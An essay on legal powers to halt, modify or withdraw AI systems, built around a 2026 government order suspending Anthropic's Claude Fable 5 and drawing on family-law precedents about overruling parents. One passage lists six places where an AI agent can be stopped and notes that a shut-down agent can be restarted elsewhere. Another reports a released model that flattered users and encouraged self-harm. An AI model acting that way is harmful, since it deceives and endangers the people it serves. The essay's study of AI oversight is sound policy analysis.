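# When an Outside Authority May Force an AI Developer to Halt, Change or Withdraw a System

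## What it means to overrule a developer

On Friday 12 June 2026, Trump administration officials spent hours urging the AI company Anthropic to pull Claude Fable 5, a model it had released to the public three days earlier. The talks failed, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which require a government licence before certain technology reaches foreign persons. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone but stated its disagreement in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

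An outside authority overrules a developer when it replaces the developer's decision with a legally binding one of its own. The developer is the company that builds an AI system and controls its release and operation. The authority may be a court, a regulator or a government department. Judges have dealt with a similar problem for centuries when overruling parents. They can set aside a parent's choices for a child under *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state may act as guardian for people who cannot protect themselves. Law written for AI companies is much newer; the European Union's AI Act dates from 2024.

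Officials and a company can disagree about whether the company refused at all. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked the company to fix a flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had declined to do either. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the company had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, according to Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. A developer that has weighed the evidence and refused is in a weaker position than one still asking to see it.

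### Halting, modifying and withdrawing

Halting a system means stopping it from running, or stopping work on it before any customer uses it. Modifying it means changing how it behaves or who may use it. Withdrawing it means taking it off the market.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or its use inside the company, even before anyone has bought it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A system that acts by itself is harder to halt. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone could stop an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks through other software: the model, its connections to tools, the server the program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the chips and the electricity. Different firms usually control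 them. If the developer stops the model from answering, purchases the agent has already ordered may still go through. If the operator shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. So an order that only tells a company to "stop the AI" leaves much unspecified, including which of the six it must shut down.

Taking a system off the market may leave existing customers still using it. The EU's AI Act has a further term, recall, which Perez notes extends to disabling systems customers already have.

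An outside authority can restrict a system without shutting it down. One way is to limit who can use it. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that access to Mythos 5, Fable's less restricted counterpart, was restored at the end of June for roughly 100 vetted US institutions. A regulator could also limit what a system is used for, by ordering filters like those Anthropic itself built into Fable 5, which sent requests touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Other measures limit the channels through which people reach a system. Chinese rules from 2026 require app stores to remove an offending human-like chatbot app, and Perez points out that this measure targets the app and not the service behind it.

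The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill from July, lists such steps in the most detail. It would require large developers to be able to cut off a single account or a suspicious pattern of use as well as the whole model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider a graduated scheme based on how severe and immediate the risk was. Under it, a company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to weigh the chance that the measure itself would disrupt critical infrastructure.

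An order that restricts some users will affect others too if the developer cannot apply it to those users alone. On paper, the June order restricted only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so the order led to a withdrawal for all users, which Rozenshtein calls a "global kill switch".

### Hosted and open-weight models

Which of these orders can work depends on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter customers' requests, alter the model or cut a customer off at any time after release. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes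 such releases as one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already published.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares two releases. In the first, outside evaluators found that a newly released model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the developer could reverse the release. In the second, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and had no way to reverse the release. People download that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

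Suppose a regulator ordered OpenAI to halt, change or withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. A halt would stop only OpenAI's own copies. An order to change the model would produce a new version that no one has to install, a limit on fixes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes for open-weight models in general. Users who did install it could remove any safeguards OpenAI had added. Withdrawal would achieve the most, because hosting sites can remove the files, which the report rates as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It would not affect the copies people already have.

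Maldonado concludes that a switch-off power applies fully only to hosted models, and that for open weights the time to act is before publication. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly fits this view, since it lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Maldonado also argues that before restricting a hosted American model, the government should have to show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. Otherwise users move to models that no US authority can patch or switch off. That seems right if the substitute is as good, but if it is only close, a restriction still gains time. It may not gain much, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones.

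A developer is also harder to overrule when it is foreign. US officials spent part of the summer of 2026 considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, from the startup Moonshot AI, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. The US government could penalise American firms for hosting or using Kimi K3, but it has little power over Moonshot, and Moonshot could not recall the released copies even if it wanted to.

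### Orders, requests, promises, contracts and lawsuits

A compulsory order, backed by penalties or the force of law, binds the developer even if it disagrees. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, for instance, a company that defied an emergency order would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Governments also press companies without legally obliging them to comply.

The simplest of these is a request. In April 2026 Anthropic was letting about 50 organisations use a preview version of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it proposed adding roughly 70 more. White House officials told the company that they opposed the plan. *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that they cited security, and that some also worried Anthropic lacked the computing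 power to serve so many customers without hampering the government's own use. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the objection and that Anthropic declined to comment. Neither story mentions an order, a statute or a penalty. In June Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, exceeding the total of about 120 that the White House had opposed. The administration may have changed its mind by then, but it had no order to lift.

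A government's request carries more force when the government has shown what it is willing to do if a company refuses. Later in June, with the controls on Fable 5 still in place, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and complied under protest, according to Perez. One person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Such a request can have nearly the same effect as an order, but it gives the company nothing to appeal.

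A voluntary commitment is a promise the developer makes in advance. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme in which developers may give agencies up to 30 days to test a new model before wider release. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a developer could apparently release its model over the government's objections because taking part is voluntary, though it would risk legal and financial backlash. In September, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

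A contract term binds a company because the company agreed to it. Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense barred certain military and surveillance uses of its models, and when the department sought to remove those limits in early 2026, it was, at least at first, a customer asking for better terms. A court that awards damages makes the developer pay for harm already done but leaves it free to continue. If the court also grants an injunction ordering the developer to stop, it has overruled the developer.

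Public authorities seldom force a stop when AI systems cause harm. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and 1,213 incidents remained after screening. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, the largest group, 76, came from private decisions, such as a developer pulling its own product. Agencies or executives ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, so public compulsion ended about 8 per cent of the incidents. These figures are rough because the two models initially agreed on what had stopped the system in only about 80 per cent of cases, and the database covers only reported harms. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop.

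### Proof, hearings and review

Where an authority does have the power to compel a developer, much depends on procedure, including the standard of proof, which is how strongly someone must show a fact before the authority may act on it. A shop manager might move a cashier off the till on a suspicion but want camera footage before dismissing them. American courts grade proof from reasonable suspicion, through "more likely than not" (the usual test in civil cases), to proof beyond reasonable doubt. How serious the danger must be is a separate question. The *FRONTIER Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition doesn't specify how sure the Secretary of Commerce must be that such an incident will happen.

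A prior hearing gives the developer a chance to answer before the order takes effect. Emergency powers often omit this step. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

An authority issues a provisional order, which is short-lived, before a full finding or hearing, and a final order after one. For example, an inspector might close a restaurant kitchen under a provisional order while a laboratory tests the chicken, and issue a final order after getting the results.

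In judicial review, a court checks whether the authority acted lawfully. Perez notes that courts review agency orders only afterwards, and winning may not settle much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the halt, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew its order and issued a second one to the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the original ruling had applied only to the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

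Five questions distinguish one compulsory order from another. The answer to one affects how much another matters. Weak evidence is easier to accept for an order that lapses in a week than for one with no end date, and skipping the hearing does less harm where a court can review the order within days.

1. Who decides? A judge has to wait for someone to bring a case. A regulator or a minister can act unprompted, sometimes within hours.
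2. What must the authority show? This takes in the gravity of the harm, the standard of proof, and whose expertise counts when the developer's engineers and the government's disagree.
3. Does the developer get a hearing first? If not, it matters how soon afterwards one comes, and whether the developer sees the evidence.
4. How long does the order last? It may run to a fixed date, or until the developer meets a stated condition, or until the authority chooses to lift it.
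5. Who reviews it? The reviewer may be an independent court or the same official who issued the order, and the order may or may not stay in force while the review goes on.

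## When courts and the state overrule parents

*Parens patriae* is Latin for "parent of the country". English monarchs at first used the power for money: from at least the thirteenth century they took control of property owners who could not manage their own affairs, and collected the rents. The protective version most plausibly dates from the seventeenth century, according to Dwyer (2025), in *Clarifying Parens Patriae*. Responsibility for children and mentally incapable adults then moved to the Court of Chancery, whose judges had a general duty to do justice among the king's subjects. They began by appointing guardians and looking after a child's property. Later they also stepped in when a parent abused or neglected a child, and courts gradually came to count a lack of schooling or preventive health care as neglect. (American state attorneys general also sue on behalf of their residents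 under the name *parens patriae*, which is a separate use.)

Dwyer argues that officials who take over a decision in a child's life should act as fiduciaries, who owe undivided loyalty to one person, as a trustee does to a beneficiary. They should not trade the child's interests against other people's, as officials acting for everyone may do when they build a road. The Supreme Court of Canada took that view in *Re Eve* (1986), when it refused a mother permission to consent to the sterilisation of her intellectually disabled daughter. The court held that its power to decide for the daughter existed for her benefit, so it could not consider the hardship that others might suffer.

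Other judges weigh more people's interests. In a US case from 2000 about grandparents' visits, Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, wrote that a parent's interests must be balanced against those of the state and the child. By contrast, a judge acting as the child's fiduciary cannot order an operation to save public money, or refuse to order one out of sympathy for the parents. Dwyer does accept that the state may first decide how much it will spend on everyone, after which the judge picks the best available option for the child.

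### The presumption in favour of parents

American judges start by presuming that parents act in their child's interests. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained why in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about children in Georgia's state mental hospitals. Under Georgia law a parent could apply to have a child admitted, and the hospital's superintendent decided whether the child was ill and suitable for treatment. Some of the children sued, and a lower court held that the state owed them a formal hearing before an impartial tribunal.

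The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Burger wrote that parents have the maturity, experience and judgement that children lack, and that affection generally leads them to do what is best for the child. Some parents abuse or neglect their children, which Burger thought called for caution but did not justify dropping this presumption for everyone else. A decision does not pass from parents to officials merely because it carries a risk or the child dislikes it. For instance, parents can still refuse to pay for cosmetic surgery when their child complains.

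However, the Court required a neutral person to examine each hospital admission, with the authority to overrule the parents and turn the child away, and it required periodic reviews afterwards. The neutral person could be a doctor on the hospital's own staff. Burger doubted that a judge would make better psychiatric decisions than a psychiatrist, and feared that a courtroom contest would set parent and child against each other when the child needed the parent's help.

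The record suggests that doctors did turn children away, with one hospital rejecting half the children referred to it and another about a quarter. But average stays ranged from 71 days at one hospital to 456 at another. The lower court had also found 46 children who could have done better somewhere less restrictive, if such a place had existed, and a check on admission does little for children in that position.

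A legislature can also set the presumption aside for a whole class of activities, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) shows. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty. One evening in December 1941, the two were offering religious magazines to passers-by on a street in Brockton, though nobody had taken one from Betty. State law barred girls under 18 from selling goods in the street. A school attendance officer who had warned Prince before gave them five minutes to leave.

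Prince appealed against her convictions, citing religious freedom and a parent's right to bring up a child. The Court upheld the convictions. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that the state, as *parens patriae*, may require school attendance and restrict child labour even when a parent objects on religious grounds. Religious freedom, he wrote, did not include the liberty to expose a child "to ill health or death", and parents who might be free to become martyrs themselves were not free to make martyrs of children too young to choose.

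Massachusetts never had to show that Betty was in danger. Justice Frank Murphy argued in dissent that the state should have had to prove a grave and immediate danger, and that the record contained no sign of one. His position was close to a harm threshold, the rule that the state may intervene only when the decision-maker's choice risks serious harm. The majority let the legislature judge the risk for all children at once. That is quicker and more predictable than requiring proof in each case, but it also covers a child like Betty, whose aunt was standing a few steps away.

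Ending a parent's rights altogether takes stronger evidence. New York officials had removed three children from John and Annie Santosky, and a judge later ended the couple's parental rights after finding neglect on a "fair preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary civil test of more likely than not. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence, a standard between that test and "beyond reasonable doubt". Thirty-five states already required stronger evidence than New York did.

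Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, stressed that the parents' loss was severe and permanent. Mistakes were also likely because the legal tests were vague, the parents in such cases were often poor, and the state's caseworkers both investigated the family and testified against it. The state could also try again if it lost. After failing to end the Santoskys' rights in 1976, it filed a new case in 1978.

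A New York appeal court had defended the lower standard of proof as a fair balance between the parents' rights and the child's. Blackmun thought the court had misunderstood whose interests were opposed, because the child shares the parents' interest in avoiding a wrongful separation until the state proves them unfit. Under New York's procedure, the judge could choose a home by asking what was best for the child only after that finding, so the best-interests standard could not by itself justify breaking up a family.

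The dissenters, led by Justice William Rehnquist, would have judged New York's procedures as a whole, since parents there had a right to lawyers and several hearings. Blackmun replied that lawyers and hearings give a judge information, but only the standard of proof determines how sure the judge must be. He also argued that the standard had to be set in advance, which seems right because a judge who chooses it after hearing the evidence can choose one that allows the result they want.

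In both *Parham* and *Santosky*, the Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The outcomes differed largely because of how permanent the decisions were. In *Parham*, doctors reviewed a child's hospital stay and could end it, whereas in *Santosky*, New York's lawyer conceded that no finding of permanent neglect had ever been reversed through the one legal procedure open to parents.

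### The English procedure, step by step

English judges mostly rely on the *Children Act 1989*. Its drafters assumed that children usually do best in their own families, and The Open University's *The principle of non-intervention* describes the resulting aim as minimum state intervention. The longer an order under the Act can last, the more the authorities have to show to get it.

In an emergency, a police officer can keep a child safe for up to 72 hours without going to court if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. The officer must tell the parents what is happening and, where practicable, find out what the child wants, according to Child Law Advice's *Police powers of protection emergency protection orders*.

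If social workers suspect harm but cannot examine the child, they can ask a court for a child assessment order, which lasts at most seven days. They must take reasonable steps to notify the parents before the hearing, and a child who understands enough to make an informed decision may refuse the examination.

An emergency protection order goes further, because it allows the applicant to remove the child from home. Under section 44 of the *Children Act 1989*, the court needs reasonable cause to believe that the child is likely to suffer significant harm unless the child is removed or kept where they are. The court can also make the order if social workers show that the parents are unreasonably refusing them urgent access to the child. It does not have to find that anyone has already harmed the child.

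The Act compensates for this low bar by limiting the order. It lasts up to eight days, and the court can extend it once, by up to seven more. The applicant may do only what is reasonably required for the child's welfare, given how short the order is, and must return the child as soon as it appears safe. Parents normally keep reasonable contact. The court can sometimes exclude a dangerous adult from the house so that the child can stay, if another adult there is able and willing to look after the child and agrees to the arrangement.

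Section 45 of the *Children Act 1989* rules out any appeal against an emergency order. A parent may ask the court to cancel the order unless they had notice of the hearing and attended it, but nobody may ask once the court has extended it. The main protection for a parent who was present is that the order lasts only a short time.

A care order places a child in the care of the local authority, the council responsible for children's services. It can last for years. Child Law Advice's *Care orders* explains that only a local authority or the NSPCC, a children's charity, may apply for one, so a judge cannot start the case. A judge who is worried about a child can order the council to investigate, but the council decides whether to apply.

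Section 31 sets a two-part threshold. The child must be suffering significant harm or be likely to suffer it. The harm must also result from care below what it would be reasonable to expect of a parent, or from the child being beyond parental control. Harm includes damage to emotional development and the effects of seeing someone else ill-treated. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family law, describes "significant" as serious enough to justify state intervention in a family's life. When the question concerns health or development, the judge compares the child with a similar child, so for a boy with a disability the judge considers what one could expect of a boy with that disability.

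The applicant must prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely than not. The threshold for predicting harm is lower. In a UK Supreme Court case about a girl taken into care at birth, Lord Wilson explained that harm is "likely" if there is a real possibility of it, but that this conclusion must rest on facts the court has found proved. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court hands down key ruling on care orders and 'significant harm'* reports that the parties agreed on this reading. So a council could not win by showing only that a mother might have injured an earlier baby. It would have to prove that she did, or prove other facts that showed a risk to the next one.

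While a case is pending, the court can make an interim care order if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the threshold is met, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Key facts checklists*. The court must aim to finish the case within 26 weeks. It may extend that period by up to eight weeks at a time, only if necessary to resolve the case justly.

Once the harm threshold is crossed, the judge must still decide whether to make an order. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) confirms that a judge deals with harm first and only then with the child's welfare, which section 1 of the *Children Act 1989* makes the paramount consideration at that stage. The judge looks at the range of available orders and must not make one unless it would be better for the child than making no order.

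Lawyers often call this last requirement the "no order principle", but it does not mean that judges should lean against making an order. Litigation Letter's *No 'no order principle'* reports that the Court of Appeal held in *Re G* that the rule creates no presumption either way, and that the judge simply has to ask whether an order would help. The requirement can still prevent an order even when harm is proved. For example, a council might prove that a girl has suffered harm from her father's drinking, but the judge might decide that a care order would do nothing for her now that he has moved out.

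### Charlie Gard

In 2017 a case involving Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested whether the significant-harm threshold also protects parents who disagree with doctors. Charlie Gard was a baby with a rare inherited disease that deprives cells of energy. By early that year he could not breathe unaided or move his arms and legs, and his doctors thought his brain damage was severe and permanent. His parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, an experimental treatment nobody had tried on a patient with his form of the disease. They had raised more than £1 million from donors, so the dispute was not about funding.

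In *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates*, the hospital asked the High Court to declare that it would be lawful and in Charlie's best interests to withdraw his ventilator, give him only palliative care and not give him the therapy. His parents opposed this through their own lawyers. A separate guardian, from the public body that represents children in family cases, spoke for Charlie and also had a barrister. The guardian, whose job was to form an independent view of what was good for him, agreed with the hospital.

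Mr Justice Francis applied the best-interests standard, with a strong presumption in favour of preserving life. Nobody could be certain how much pain Charlie felt. But the American neurologist who had offered the therapy accepted that it could not reverse structural brain damage, and Francis found that it had practically no prospect of helping Charlie. On 11 April he ruled for the hospital.

On appeal the parents argued that the judge had used the wrong test. They relied on the case of Ashya King, whose parents had won permission in 2014 to take him to Prague for a form of radiotherapy his English hospital did not offer. They said that when parents propose a viable alternative treatment, a court should be able to stop them only if their choice is likely to cause the child significant harm.

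The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in May. It held that the King case set no such rule for disputes about treatment. The argument also failed on the facts, because Francis had found that the therapy offered no real benefit and so was not a viable alternative. The threshold would not have helped the parents either, because keeping Charlie on a ventilator with no prospect of improvement was likely to harm him significantly.

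In June three Supreme Court justices refused to hear a further appeal. Lady Hale, giving their reasons, said that the *Children Act 1989* makes the child's welfare paramount in these cases, and that a child in a serious dispute needs an independent voice, which the parents alone cannot supply. The European Court of Human Rights then declared the parents' complaint inadmissible. It did not need to choose between the welfare test and the significant harm test, because the English courts had also found a risk of significant harm.

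Doctors kept Charlie on the ventilator throughout, because withdrawing it would have made the appeals pointless. In July the hospital returned to the High Court after other specialists claimed to have new evidence. The American neurologist examined Charlie, and new scans showed that his muscles had wasted too far for the treatment to help. His parents ended their challenge on 24 July, and he died four days later.

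The English courts did leave parents in a weaker position than section 31 might suggest. A council must prove significant harm before it can take a child into care, but a hospital that wants to override parents about treatment only has to show that its plan is in the child's best interests. The difference can be defended because a treatment order leaves the child in the family. It is harder to defend when the order leads to the child's death, as it did in Charlie's case. The finding of harm is therefore important, because it means his parents would have lost under either rule.

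### Diekema's harm principle and Gillam's zone

Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician and ethicist, argued for a harm threshold in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004). He objected that nobody holds parents to the best-interests standard in ordinary life. Parents move house for a job, feed their children chips and divide their money between siblings, and no official asks whether each choice was best for each child. On this view, the state should override parents only when their decision is harmful enough, not whenever the doctor's is better.

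Diekema would let the state intervene only if all eight of these conditions hold:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so someone must act now to prevent it.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven effectiveness, so it will probably prevent the harm.
5. The treatment does not itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits over burdens is significantly better than that of the parents' choice.
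6. No other option would prevent the harm while intruding less on the parents' authority and being more acceptable to them.
7. The state could intervene in the same way in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

In *The Zone of Parental Discretion* (2016), Lynn Gillam, a clinical ethicist in Melbourne, describes a zone in which parents may decide even if their choice is not the best one for the child. The zone ends where the choice would probably harm the child. Gillam designed it as a tool for doctors who are deciding whether to challenge a family, and it requires less of them than Diekema's list does. They have to compare what will probably happen to the child under each plan, including the effects of overruling the parents.

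### A refused transfusion and a refused cream

Suppose a six-year-old girl, Maya, loses a lot of blood in a car crash. Her doctors expect her to die within hours without a transfusion, but her parents refuse one because of their religion. Her brother has a mild skin infection. A cream would clear it in one week instead of three, but the parents would rather let it heal by itself.

Under the best-interests standard, a judge would order the transfusion. The judge would consider the parents' faith, but Maya is too young to have accepted or rejected it, and she would die without the transfusion. American courts reach the same result. In 1968 the US Supreme Court, citing *Prince*, upheld a Washington State law that allowed transfusions for children over their parents' religious objections.

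The cream is a harder case because it is better for the boy than no cream. A judge who looked only at his health would have to order it. In practice no council would bring the case, and a judge who heard it could decide that a court order would harm the family more than two extra weeks of spots would. The standard gives a sensible answer here because of the rule that an order must be better than no order.

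Diekema's conditions justify overruling the parents in Maya's case but not in the case of the cream. Maya's risk of death is serious and imminent, transfusion works, its risks are small by comparison, and nothing else would save her in time. The state could plausibly do the same for every such child, and most parents would probably agree. The cream case fails the first condition, which is enough to rule out intervention. Under Gillam's zone, parents may likewise make a slightly worse choice about the cream, but they may not let Maya die.

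Suppose Maya needs an operation in three months, and the surgeon wants permission to transfuse her if something goes wrong. The harm is no longer imminent, and her doctors could use the time to raise her blood count with iron or find a surgeon experienced in operating with little blood loss. On Diekema's list, the state should wait, or at least try those options first. A judge asking what is best for Maya could reasonably give permission now, for use only in an emergency, since this has no downside for her and might save her life. The choice between the tests matters when, as here, the danger is real but not imminent.

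Diekema's list also fits Charlie Gard's case badly, because Diekema wrote it for parents who refuse a treatment and Charlie's parents wanted one. A court applying the list would have to treat continued ventilation as the harm and its withdrawal as the intervention, and would then struggle to say what "proven effectiveness" means.

### Replies and recent changes

Giles Birchley defended the best-interests standard in *Harm is all you need?* (2016), arguing that "harm" has the same problems critics find in "best interests": it is too vague and too open to personal values. Johan Bester also defended the standard, in *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard* (2018). Birchley's argument has some force, since the judges in Charlie's case disagreed with his parents about whether a ventilator was harming him. But a harm threshold still changes who wins a doubtful case, because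 the parents' choice stands if nobody can show serious harm, whereas under best interests the judge has to choose.

Under Dwyer's fiduciary argument, a judge may consider only the child, so a threshold that exists to respect the parents' own authority is suspect. Guardians of incapable adults get no such protection for their personal preferences, and Dwyer puts the burden of justification on anyone who wants to treat children differently. A defender of thresholds could reply that they also serve children, because investigations frighten families and officials make mistakes. Burger made much the same point about hearings in *Parham*.

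English courts have continued to apply the best interests test. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused another appeal based on significant harm, from the parents of Alfie Evans, a toddler on a ventilator in Liverpool. Hospitals don't always win under this test. In 2019 the High Court refused to let a London hospital withdraw ventilation from Tafida Raqeeb, a five-year-old with a severe brain injury, and her parents moved her to a hospital in Italy. Parliament responded to these cases in the Health and Care Act 2022 by ordering a review of such disputes, but it did not change the test.

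In 2026 Parliament repealed a presumption that it had added to the *Children Act 1989* in 2014, according to The Transparency Project's *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026). In disputes between separated parents, judges had presumed that a child benefits from the involvement of both, where that is safe. Judges are to make an open-minded inquiry instead. The government's reason was evidence that the process could leave children at risk, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Government moves to protect children from abusive parents*. The repeal doesn't change the threshold a council must meet before it takes a child from both parents.

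The Victims and Courts Act, which became law in the spring, works more like the Massachusetts statute in *Prince*. It restricts how certain offenders may use their parental responsibility, as the Ministry of Justice's *Victims come first in new justice law* describes. It covers people sentenced to four years or more for serious child sexual abuse, and cases where a child was born from rape. A criminal court has established the facts before the restriction applies, to a higher standard of proof than a family court would use.

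### What an override rule could borrow

Under a presumption in favour of the existing decision-maker, whoever wants to intervene must justify doing so. Burger based the presumption on parents' better judgement and their affection for the child. Anyone who applies it to another decision-maker, such as a company, has to ask whether that decision-maker has either.

Section 31 requires more than a certain level of harm. It also links the harm to care that falls short of a reasonable parent's, so a careful mother does not lose her child because the child is very ill. Diekema's list has no such requirement, so the state could use it to overrule loving, thoughtful parents. A rule meant to stop a danger quickly need not require fault, but a rule that takes something away permanently probably should.

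The harder a measure is to undo, the stronger the proof should be, and whoever drafts the rules should set the standard of proof before any dispute begins. Most override rules deal with harm that has not happened yet, so Lord Wilson's distinction is especially useful. An authority may act on a real possibility of harm, but it must first prove the facts behind that prediction.

Separate representation is useful when both sides claim to speak for the person at risk. Charlie's doctors and parents each said they wanted what was best for him, but the doctors also had their professional judgement at stake, and the parents stood to lose their son. The guardian had no such stake. A guardian can still be wrong, and one who always agreed with the hospital would add little, but the judge gets a view that neither side controls.

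The least restrictive measure is the one that removes the danger with the least change, such as excluding a violent partner so that a child can stay at home. An authority can choose it only if the law provides more than one remedy. Georgia's doctors could refuse to admit a child to a hospital, but they could not create the foster home or therapeutic camp the child needed instead.

A time limit makes the authority justify the measure again without the parent having to start a new case. But it makes up for weak evidence only if the measure can be undone when the time runs out. A child can go home after eight days in foster care, but withdrawing Charlie's ventilator would have been irreversible, so his doctors kept it running until the court proceedings ended.

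## How developers differ from parents

*Raising AI*, by De Kai, who built an early online translation service, describes AI as a child and the public as its parents, because AI copies what people do. A review of the book, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, objects that children also copy classmates and neighbours, who are not their parents. The reviewer argues that parents take responsibility for a child, control its early surroundings and help to shape its values, and that users of an AI system do none of these things. The reviewer instead compares the engineers who train a model to its early parents, the firms that deploy it to parents who take over later, and users to the community it moves through. The reviewer also compares regulators to child protective services, the American agencies that step in when parents fail, and calls those agencies underfunded, inconsistent and sometimes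 harmful.

The reviewer seems right about who the parents would be. But a company can have a parent's powers without the judgement and affection that, in Burger's view, gave parents a claim to be left alone.

Other writers distrust such comparisons. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn of an "analogy trap", in which policymakers file AI under a familiar heading such as product or platform and inherit rules that don't fit. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI. A writer at TechCentral.ie, criticising the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's appeal to maternal instincts, says that AI needs no parents because it is technology. These are good reasons not to copy family law wholesale, but it can still help to ask whether each reason for deferring to parents also applies to a company.

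### Affection and revenue

A developer has revenue to protect, rivals who will take its customers if it stops, and investors who expect a return. Its staff may care a great deal about the people who use the product, but unlike parents, they work for a company that can overrule them for financial reasons.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) contrasts parents with OpenMind, an imaginary company that builds a conscious digital mind called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Parents may have a child whom they plan to love for the child's own sake, whereas OpenMind creates Emma because she will be useful. Raising children is also part of what makes many people's lives worthwhile, while a company has no life that can go well or badly. This difference affects how much an authority should hesitate to intervene. Part of what troubled Blackmun in *Santosky*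 was the parents' own loss, which nobody could compensate. A company would mostly lose money, which a government could repay if its decision turned out to be wrong.

Several developers say they work for more than profit. Bradley and Saad quote OpenAI's aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's website has a similar statement. A stated mission is some evidence of care, and stronger evidence if the company has given up revenue for it. But a mission can also make a company harder to persuade, because managers who believe the world is safer with their firm in the lead have a reason beyond profit to keep a risky model running.

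The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* asks whether companies that talk about care are taking on the moral authority of caregivers while mainly serving themselves. The worry has some basis in how the products work. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes assistants for advice or companionship that developers design to seem attentive and constant, and to invite users to rely on them. The paper therefore turns to fiduciary duties, which require the same undivided loyalty that Dwyer wants from officials who decide for a child. A developer that accepted and kept such duties would have something like a parent's loyalty, but only towards its users. If a user planned to shut down a power station, that loyalty would not protect the town that lost its electricity.

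A developer shouldn't get the special deference that parents get. But as with any other business, whoever wants to restrict it should have to give a good reason.

### Who is in danger

A court that overrules parents is usually protecting their child, whereas an authority that overrules an AI developer is usually protecting other people from the system. Dwyer separates *parens patriae* from the "police power", under which the state acts for society as a whole and settles conflicts between people's rights. Most orders against AI developers fall under the police power.

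Unlike the court in *Re Eve*, an official using the police power may weigh everybody's interests. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model has to consider the losses to a hospital that uses it to read scans and to a small firm whose only product is built on it. The best-interests standard is of little use here because no single person's interests could settle the question, so a harm threshold fits better.

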